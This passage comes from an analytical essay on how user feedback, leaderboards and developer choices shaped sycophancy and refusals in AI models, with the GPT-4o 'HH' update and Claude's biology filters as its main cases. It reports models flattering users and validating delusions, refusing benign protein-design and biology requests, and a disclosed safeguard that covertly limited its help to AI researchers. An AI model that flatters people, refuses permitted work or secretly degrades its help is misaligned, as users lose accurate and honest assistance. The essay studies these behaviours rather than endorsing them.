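Cheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return but did not observe whether they did. Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants' choices a real consequence by carrying out one of them for 1% of participants, but the incentive was weak because the consequence was a single short chat. Ratings of usefulness and enjoyment, which had no consequence, also fell. The difference between stated and incentivized preferences therefore can't explain why the two studies disagree.

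Sycophancy may affect users' behavior less than it affects their ratings. Naveed and Fain's participants exchanged 3.57 rounds of messages per discussion with the objective persona and 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the three-week study, dropout rates did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants. But participants in both studies were paid, which gave them a reason to stay that ordinary users don't have.

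The timing of a rating can also matter. According to The Decoder, Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that users at first rated even some harmful ones positively. A company that selects on immediate ratings may therefore find that users reward sycophancy more strongly than it would if it selected on whether they were still customers six months later.

### From a preference to the next version

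Users' tastes change a model only if something carries them into training or into the choice of what to release. One route is preference data, the pairs of answers used in preference training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, estimated slopes from the helpfulness comparisons in hh-rlhf, a dataset from Anthropic. They described each pair of responses by 23 features and fitted a logistic regression, which in outline has the form

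P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = Σ β(x_A − x_B)

Each x is a feature and each β is its slope with the other features held fixed. If β were 0.2 for matching the user's beliefs, a response that matched them would beat an otherwise equal one that didn't 55% of the time. In the regression, matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted people's choices. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

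Later work narrowed this finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines hh-rlhf and two other collections with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. The responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the gap varied between datasets. The largest gaps often appeared where agreement was appropriate, so some of the apparent reward for sycophancy may have been a reward for agreeing with people who were right.

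Preference data therefore seems to favour sycophancy slightly overall, though the effect is strong in some places and absent in others. How much of it carries over to the next version depends on the training. In Yang and colleagues' open models, preference training often added no sycophancy.

According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, claims that developers deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality. If his account is accurate, this was a design change made in response to the market. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data for GPT-4o would be a less deliberate way for user reactions to make a model sycophantic.

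### Rankings by popular vote

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by user votes, is a selecting environment in its own right. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single strength r:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

The curve is the same as in the regression on preference data, but a single score now combines everything voters like about a model, including accuracy, length, formatting and flattery. Brand reputation can't sway voters because they don't see the brand.

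A high rank on Arena brings press coverage and standing in the industry, so developers have a reason to select models that win votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million contests and found that Arena let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the top scorer among many variants selects strongly for whatever voters reward. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 variants lies on average about two standard deviations above the mean, though some of that lead is luck. Suppose the rate at which variants agree with mistaken users has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and a correlation of 0.3 with their scores. The winner would then agree with mistaken users about 2 × 0.3 × 5 = 3 percentage points more often than the average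 variant, even if nobody at the company looked at agreement.

Votes can also enter training directly. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, but they disclose this and support their case with public records and their own test submissions.

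A winning variant affects the public only if the company releases it. Meta's Llama 4 entry on Arena was an experimental version that differed from the model people could download. Singh and colleagues warn that Arena did not guarantee that a ranked model matched the public one. When the two differ, the company can advertise the ranking, but the trait voters favored may never reach users.

Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every score, limit private variants to perhaps three at a time, sample models more fairly, and remove models evenly and openly. Arena had already promised consistent sampling in December 2024, but they report that disparities continued. A limit of three would weaken selection considerably, because the best of three variants averages only about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The winner in the example would then be 1.3 points more agreeable than average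 instead of 3. But none of the proposals would change what voters like. The study did not measure sycophancy, and the re-examined preference data, which included Arena votes, suggests that any reward for it is modest.

### People who choose and companies that buy

Nearly all this evidence comes from people rating an assistant that was talking to them. When a business buys a model, the person who chooses it is often not the person it flatters. A bank that uses an assistant to check loan documents loses money if the assistant accepts a clerk's mistakes, so it has a reason to prefer a model that points out errors. A companionship app that earns more the longer people chat has the opposite incentive. A software firm may let its programmers pick the model, in which case their personal tastes matter again. These predictions are based on incentives, and the experiments on individual users don't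 test them.

A developer that serves both consumers and businesses faces an average of their slopes, weighted by how much each group matters to it. If consumers bring in 60% of revenue with a slope of +0.2, and businesses bring in 40% with a slope of −0.3, the weighted slopes cancel out: 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0. A single model for both groups would then face no net pressure, even though both care about the trait.

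## What does the GPT-4o episode show about feedback and choice?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The company published two explanations soon afterwards. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. The company and these employees agree on most of the sequence of events but differ on how clearly anyone warned of flattery before the release.

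### What changed in training

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two explanations, OpenAI says that it wanted a more intuitive default personality and "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, dated 2 May, it says that engineers had combined several changes, including changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It does not say what the primary signal measured.

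Some invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of w in the total reward and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favors the candid answer as long as w is below one third. If the weight on ratings starts at zero and two changes each raise it by 0.2, training still favors candor after either change alone, but with both, w is 0.4 and training favors flattery. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would have seen nothing wrong, which fits OpenAI's remark that each had looked beneficial individually. Removing either change would remove the whole effect, so there is no correct way to divide it between them.

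OpenAI called this an early assessment. The employees' explanation is simpler. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither explanation includes a figure for any single change. Both could be true, since a small change in weight can have a large effect near the tipping point.

The role of memory is less clear. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Calacci's tests with stored user profiles, published later that year, found large increases in agreement, but they did not include the April update.

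GPT-4o had also learned from users' preferences long before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) is a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted on his blog as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The article describes a method known inside OpenAI as "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily in this way barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the voting site also known as Chatbot Arena. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

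If that account is right, the April signal strengthened a pressure that had existed since 2024. Comparing the April update with the version just before it would then miss any sycophancy GPT-4o had already learned from its users.

### The candidate called HH

OpenAI's engineers made many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company used intelligence and safety evaluations to narrow these to a handful, which it then A/B tested on some of its users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

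Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a vibe check. A member of the team said they found it "off" because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

In its own account, OpenAI confirms the good test results and says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. But it also says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The two accounts are compatible only if the Slack discussion wasn't part of the formal test. This matters for judging how much the managers knew when they approved HH.

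OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The managers therefore had numbers in favor of HH and only impressions against it. OpenAI says it launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried it, and that this was "the wrong call".

The best evidence that OpenAI did not want a sycophantic model is its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), noted that the document has a whole section against sycophancy. He found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from those it had written down. The published rule makes it less likely that sycophancy was an agreed aim, though it doesn't show what managers rewarded from day to day.

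It is less certain that the A/B test made the released model more sycophantic. If all the finalists had learned from the same user ratings, HH may have flattered no more than the others, and the test would have failed to catch the problem without adding to it. If HH did flatter more than the others, choosing it made the released model more sycophantic. Neither OpenAI nor the Times has published the scores that would show which happened.

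### Release and rollback

The release of the GPT-4o update began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users soon posted examples of excessive praise. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Fortune describes another exchange in which a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and GPT-4o called this "incredibly powerful".

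Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

There are two possible reasons why the model won its A/B tests and then provoked such a reaction. OpenAI's first explanation was that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Praise that is pleasant in one answer can become tiresome by the twentieth. The complaints may also have come from a minority. An A/B test averages over everyone, so a model can win if most people like it slightly more, even if a few can't stand it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even if only 1% objected, that would have been 5 million people.

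Some sycophancy survived the rollback because it came with skills OpenAI wanted. The company went back to a version from late March, called GG internally. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

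That admission limits what the case can show about other companies. OpenAI explained itself because the flattery was obvious within hours. An update that made an assistant agree with mistaken users a few percentage points more often might have led to no outcry and no public explanation from any company. Such episodes could be common or very rare among other developers.

### The replacement, the protest and the return

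OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and described the new model as "less effusively agreeable". Many users protested. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed course within 24 hours and let paying customers use GPT-4o again. Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI handled the launch badly (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

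The users who protested had lost more than GPT-4o's flattery. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a study by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the #Keep4o campaign on X. About 27% showed emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% came from people who depended on it for their work. Lai concludes that neither explains the collective protest and that the decisive trigger was the loss of choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts over nine days, so they are weak evidence of what most ChatGPT users wanted.

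The two models also differed in many ways besides agreeableness. Platformer judged GPT-5 clearly better at coding and creative writing, and often faster. Users who still preferred GPT-4o may have valued its warmth, its familiarity or its habit of taking their side, and we can't tell from the protest which of these mattered.

Whatever the reasons, the reaction influenced later versions. In October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and users got a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one. That month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to the Times, he wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI later said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's conversational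 style and warmth had helped shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

A warmer model isn't necessarily more sycophantic. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review so that it can add warmth "without it becoming overly agreeable". But the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warmer did become more sycophantic, so OpenAI's claim needs testing for each version.

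### Retirement at 0.1%

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. When it announced the decision in late January, it said only 0.1% of users still used the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates this as about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the 0.1% were applied instead to the more than 800 million weekly users the Journal had reported in December, the number would be over 800,000.

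Only paying customers could select GPT-4o, so the 0.1% figure does not prove that people had stopped liking it. If one user in twenty could choose the model, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice.

OpenAI's official reason for retiring GPT-4o was low use, which would make the retirement a case of market selection. Altman had said in August that the company would consider how many people used the model when deciding when to retire it. But The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that officials also said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. If so, OpenAI might have retired GPT-4o even if many people had still used it.

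The model also remained available to developers through the API for the time being, and some users tried to train their own versions using the original GPT-4o. Its style could therefore persist after it left ChatGPT, in copies that ChatGPT usage figures would not include.

### The steps on the grid

Most of these steps fit the four-cell grid, which classifies changes by whether the developer aimed at a trait and whether the change depended on user feedback or uptake. The rollback is harder to place. It was a design change because OpenAI aimed to reduce sycophancy, but it was also a response to the market because public complaints prompted it. Those complaints conflicted with the ratings and return visits that had favored HH, and OpenAI chose to act on the complaints.

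| Step | Place on the grid | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the ratings signal | OpenAI designed the signal, but not the flattery it favored | Company statement |
| Flattery learned from the ratings | Unintended selection | Company statement, employees |
| Flattery from fresher data or other changes | By-product, if there was any | Inferred from the company's statement |
| Choosing and releasing HH | Unintended selection, which managers accepted despite doubts | Company statement, employees |
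| Rolling HH back | Design in response to complaints, against the ratings | Company statement |
| Keeping GG | Tolerated sycophancy, of uncertain origin | Altman's post, press reporting |
| Making GPT-5 less agreeable | Design, probably against many users' tastes | Company statement, inference |
| Bringing GPT-4o back | Response to the market, with no change in the model itself | Company statement |
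| Making later versions warmer | Design in response to the market | Company statement |
| Retiring GPT-4o | Market selection if low use was the reason, design if harm was | Company statement, press reporting |

A tester who compared only the March 2025 and August 2025 versions would have missed HH, the much more sycophantic model that OpenAI released and withdrew in between. GPT-5 would have looked like a single step towards less sycophancy.

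### Several changes, or growth targets?

OpenAI attributes the April update to several changes that each looked fine separately. Some press accounts focus mainly on growth targets. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* interprets the Times investigation as showing that OpenAI optimized ChatGPT specifically to raise interaction rates.

The growth reading has a good deal of support. Turley told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, though some colleagues thought this was beside the point. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure, and HH did well on it. The Journal reports that training on user signals had produced a large jump in daily users, which a person who worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump".

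This explains why OpenAI valued a model like HH, but it doesn't show that anyone asked for flattery. The Times says the company "inadvertently" destabilized some users, and none of the employees it quotes describes an instruction to make the model more sycophantic. The managers would probably have been just as happy with a model that brought people back by other means, since they withdrew HH within days and later released a less agreeable default model, which lost some popularity as a result.

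The combination of changes may explain how the model learned to flatter, while the usage figures help explain why OpenAI released it despite testers' doubts. A company that had the same training accident but didn't care about return visits might have listened to its testers. One that cared about growth might still have had no flattering candidate to choose if it had kept its primary reward signal strong.

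OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* on 4 August 2025, a few days before GPT-5 came out. The company said it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also said that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

But in the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. People come back to a useful assistant but may also come back to a flattering one, and return rates don't show which is happening. Tracking them is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it doesn't try to hold people's attention, but it keeps in place daily return, one of the measures on which HH won. The new sycophancy tests are a better safeguard, provided their results can override return rates.

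Later in the year, it became harder to separate what OpenAI intended from the side effects it knew about. In his "code red" memo of December 2025, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and gave topping LM Arena as an example. The Journal reports that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* interprets the memo as a call for more feedback-driven engagement even if it leads to sycophancy, which goes beyond the words the Journal quotes. Still, OpenAI now knew that such signals could make a model more sycophantic, so if this happened again in a later version, it would hardly be a surprise, even if the company had not wanted it.

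### How much can A/B tests shape a model?

One forum writer who worries about A/B tests argued in late 2025 that they had probably played no major part in shaping models so far, although HH makes them look powerful. The writer reasoned that a test gives the company only one bit of information, whether to release an update. The writer expected the tests' influence to grow as companies run more of them and put more effort into personalization.

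Training on user preferences can teach a model what people like in far more detail than a handful of release decisions could. Choosing one of four equally promising candidates provides log₂ 4, or two, bits of information, so five major updates in a year, each chosen from four finalists, would provide 10 bits. OpenAI trained on paired answers that came in by the million each day, and each pair could contribute up to one bit.

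However, a choice that takes little information can have a large effect. Choosing between a candid model and a very flattering one takes only one bit of information, but it affects hundreds of millions of people. The size of the effect depends on how much the candidates differ, and in April 2025 OpenAI's training had produced at least one candidate that differed a lot from what its testers expected.

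OpenAI's account suggests that the A/B results mattered mostly because they gave the company a reason to overrule those testers. It considered holding the update back but released it because users had responded well. If the results had been neutral, OpenAI might well not have released HH. So training probably produced most of the flattery, while the A/B test was a major influence on the decision to release that version. The test's influence on one release is not evidence that A/B tests had pushed GPT-4o toward flattery month after month.

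### What the court cases have added

Families and individual users have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, and many of the cases concern GPT-4o. In February 2026 a California judge decided to combine 13 of them. One complaint, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, accuses OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market without meaningful safety testing. A lack of testing would help explain why nobody caught a problem, but not why the model became more sycophantic in April 2025.

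Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that several states were now also investigating the company, which said it was cooperating. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, citing the Journal, says that New York's attorney general subpoenaed material on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and on "model sycophancy". That material could show whether anyone at the company had discussed using flattery to bring people back.

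Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of exploiting users to raise its market value. The state claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes these claims but has not yet proved them. Eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

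The states thus allege a deliberate design choice, while OpenAI describes an accident that it corrected. The states' complaints are accusations, so they are weaker evidence than the employees' accounts of HH. Not every document from these cases would help, either. In the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal. Transcripts can show what the model told him, but explaining why it behaved that way would require training records, the scores of the candidates that lost to HH, and the messages in which managers decided to release HH.

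## How can one tell whether a change in refusals was intended?

State attorneys general can demand OpenAI's internal messages, but everyone else has to infer a developer's intentions from what it publishes. Developers publish more about refusals than about most other traits, partly because customers need to know what a product will refuse to do. Refusals are therefore a good test of how much public documents can prove about a developer's intentions.

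### The public record

OpenAI keeps old versions of its behavior specification, the Model Spec, online with their dates, so anyone can check when a rule about refusals changed. A specification is good evidence of what a company wanted, but it doesn't show what the models do.

A system card is the test report that a developer publishes with a new model, often with figures for the previous one. For instance, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses in 98.76% of tests with prohibited requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. But Anthropic ran those tests to check that the risks had stayed the same, so the figures don't show that the improvement was intended.

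Release notes list product changes by date, often in a sentence or two. Some companies also publish system prompts. Anthropic does this for its Claude apps, so outsiders can see when an instruction about refusals is added or removed. Usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model, are a weaker guide to refusals because enforcement software can block more or less than the policy forbids.

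### Four tests of intention

A published statement is strong evidence that a developer intended a change if it passes four tests.

A company's statement that it intended the change has to predate the release, because once a model is out, the company knows how it behaves and can present any result as the plan. The statement's date also needs checking, because companies edit documents after publishing them. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists edits from several days in February. Some only fix a name or a figure, but one changed the description of a commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models".

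The statement also has to name the trait and the direction of the change, as "fewer refusals of medical questions" does. "We improved safety" is too vague, because it could mean more refusals of dangerous requests or fewer refusals of harmless ones.

If a developer's statement fully explains a change in refusals, the change should appear only in the areas the statement covers. For example, if a developer announces stricter limits on hacking but refusals rise just as much for questions about tax and cooking, the limits can't be the whole explanation.

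Finally, explanations other than intent should predict a different pattern of refusals. Suppose refusals of medical questions fall, as the developer announced. A more capable model might also refuse less because it understands harmless questions better, but then refusals should fall in every subject. A fall in medicine alone would suggest that the change was intended.

### A jump between two versions of Claude

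For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models in May 2026, including three successive versions of Claude Opus. The prompts form 47 sets of three, and those within a set share a task and differ only in the target. One set asks for a molecule that binds to the human protein EGFR (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a bacterial toxin on a US government control list (dual-use, meaning the work could serve research or weapons). They sent each model every prompt five times through the API with the same short system prompt, and a panel of language models judged the responses.

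| Requests refused | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dual-use rate minus benign rate | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

The last row is Youden's J, which measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of request. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign one would score 1.

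If a prompt counts as refused when the model declines it in most of the five trials, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused exactly the same prompts. Opus 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more, 21 of them benign. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 23 would go the same way about once in four million times. The three versions were tested in the same month, so a change to Anthropic's whole API can't explain the difference.

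Weidener and colleagues call this a loss of calibration rather than a gain in safety. The loss is clear, but their benchmark couldn't have shown a gain, because the older versions already refused every dual-use prompt. Opus 4.7's safeguards might be harder to trick with disguised requests, but the researchers did not test this.

### Did the model refuse, or a filter?

Developers often surround a model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* describes classifiers that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a filter like this blocked the requests that failed, Opus 4.7 itself may be as willing to help biologists as Opus 4.6 was, and the change was in the service around the model.

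Weidener and colleagues leave the question open, but several of their results point to a filter. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts, every refusal from an Anthropic model was a block by the API's content filter. In a follow-up with 36 of the main prompts, the filter also accounted for the vast majority of refusals from the two Anthropic models they retested. Rewording the system prompt changed those two models' overall refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies.

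The pattern of the new refusals is also consistent with a filter. Of the 115 trials across the 23 prompts, 112 changed from an answer to a refusal. A model that chooses its words partly at random would probably have refused some of these prompts only some of the time, whereas a filter gives the same result every time for the same request. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused 32.3% of benign prompts, almost the same share as Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Three separately trained models would be unlikely to have such similar refusal rates unless they shared a filter.

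The paper also reports that 99.8% of 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models carry the same reason, "safety policy". This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark automatically assigns that reason to responses blocked by a provider's filter. The uniformity may therefore come from the coding rule.

Weidener and colleagues also suggest that training on human preferences may have made Opus 4.7 more cautious. That would be a change in the model, which fits poorly with their own evidence of filtering. Anthropic could settle the question by running the benign prompts with the filters off, much as it reported cybersecurity results for Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards.

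### What Anthropic had announced

When it launched Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards would "automatically detect and block" requests that indicate prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity uses. This implies more refusals of cybersecurity requests, but most of the new refusals in RefusalBench concern the design of proteins for human targets.

Anthropic's statements about biology don't predict the refusals either. Anthropic introduced its stronger protections against weapons of mass destruction with Claude Opus 4 and described them as "narrowly focused" on certain weapons-related tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the company judged Opus 4.7 not substantially different from 4.6 on any key dimension of risk. That assessment gives no obvious reason for a stricter biology filter.

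So the statements are not evidence that Anthropic intended to refuse more harmless biology requests. At least three other explanations remain, and they make different predictions.

If the new cybersecurity filter misfires on technical language, it should block other harmless technical work too. SC Media reports that users of Opus 4.7 complained that an updated classifier flagged ordinary software development, cybersecurity teaching material and computational structural biology. These complaints are not a controlled test, but they come from outside the benchmark and are consistent with its results.

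If Anthropic widened its biology filter as a precaution, the new refusals should cluster in tasks that resemble dangerous ones. This explanation also fits the evidence, because 13 of the 21 benign prompts ask the model to design a binding molecule or an entirely new protein, which is closer to making something harmful than predicting a known protein's shape.

If training made the model itself more cautious, it should generate many of the refusals itself, and they should vary from trial to trial. The evidence for a filter makes this explanation the least likely of the three.

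The over-refusal may have been a by-product of a misfiring cybersecurity filter, or Anthropic may have deliberately widened a biology filter and accepted the over-refusal for the sake of protection. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but neither requires anyone to have wanted harmless research requests to fail. User ratings are an unlikely cause, since the people affected were complaining.

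### Refusing too much on purpose

Anthropic has said it accepted such a drawback for Claude Fable 5, a later and more capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic writes that "we intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". When a classifier flags a query, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

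A simple calculation shows why a developer might choose this. Suppose a filter estimates that a request is dangerous with probability p. Answering a dangerous request costs H, and blocking a harmless one costs c. Blocking is cheaper on average when

pH > (1 − p)c, or p > c / (c + H)

If H is a million times c, the developer should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. Nearly everything it blocks may then be harmless. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic reasoned in the same way when it accepted many false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic.

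A developer that reasons this way would welcome a filter that made no mistakes. The broad block is a deliberate design change, and the needless refusals within it are a side effect that the developer foresaw and accepted but did not want.

Anthropic published this explanation in August 2026, about two months after the launch, so it fails the timing test. It is still fairly credible, because the company admitted that it had knowingly inconvenienced its customers. But a company also has some reason to describe a poor filter as a deliberately cautious one, because that sounds better. The admission also does not show what Anthropic intended with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that it released earlier.

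### Cuts in refusals and the reasons for them

In the August post, Anthropic also announced that it had retrained the classifier after rewriting the rules it learns from, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. According to the post, Fable 5 should now answer more questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. An outsider can test both predictions. If refusals had fallen equally in toxicology, the announced change would not explain the pattern.

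Anthropic presents the cut as a technical improvement that it had been working toward since the launch, but complaints probably contributed. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic came about as close as companies usually do to stating a market motive when it released the next version. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* said that the new model went some way to meet customers' complaints about safeguards, price and data retention.

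Competition gives developers another reason to reduce refusals. In RefusalBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 3.8% of benign prompts and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3.0%, so a biologist whom Claude turned away had alternatives. Weidener and colleagues write that leading developers openly compete on low rates of false refusal. Anthropic claimed that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. If complaints and competition led Anthropic to reduce refusals, the change belongs in the grid as design in response to the market. But if Anthropic would have loosened the filter anyway once it had a better one, feedback may have changed only the timing.

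The link to complaints is much clearer in another case. According to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the system card for Fable 5 disclosed that the model would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. After an outcry, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible and that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The card shows that Anthropic intended the original restriction. Complaints explain why the restriction became visible, though it stayed in place.

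OpenAI has changed its written rules as well. In February 2025 it revised the Model Spec to embrace "intellectual freedom" and to ask models to engage with controversial subjects. When it launched GPT-5 that August, OpenAI described a training method called safe completions. The model learns to give as much of an answer as is safe, whereas older training taught it to choose between full help and refusal. OpenAI said this would reduce needless refusals. In December 2025, however, it added principles that call for more caution with users under 18.

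### Did refusals fall where developers said they would?

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared four models with their successors on 726 prompts, half of them with images. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused substantially less often than their predecessors, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Refusals fell slightly in Mistral's Pixtral models and rose slightly in Alibaba's Qwen models.

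OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to cut needless refusals, but that would not explain the falls here, because professional testers wrote all 726 prompts to draw out harmful content. Safe completions might explain them, because the model would give a harmless partial answer instead of a flat refusal. But then harmful content should not have increased, and it did. GPT-4o produced something harmful for 4 to 7% of prompts, depending on whether they included an image, and GPT-5 did so for 26 to 27%. Claude's rate rose from under 3% to between 19 and 20%.

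The size of these increases is doubtful, because the paper's summary gives overall rises of only 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, which don't match its rates for the individual models. Different people also rated the two generations. If the direction is right, the models became more permissive in areas where the companies had not said they would. The extra harmful answers could be a side effect of a deliberate cut in refusals. Ford and colleagues decline to name a cause, because API access reveals nothing about training or the filters around a model.

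### Habits that run in families

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) avoided hidden filters by running 21 downloadable models on their own hardware. They found that refusals vary less within a family of models than between families. On a test built around hate speech, Llama-2-7B refused 6.62% of benign prompts and the later Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61%, while the rates for successive Qwen models stayed low. On another benchmark, the rate of needless refusals ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% across all 21 models.

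Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that each developer's post-training goals shape refusals more than a model's architecture or size does. This is plausible but not firmly established. With so few generations per family, the difference between families is not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for needless refusals). They also didn't retrain any model with different goals, which would have tested the explanation directly.

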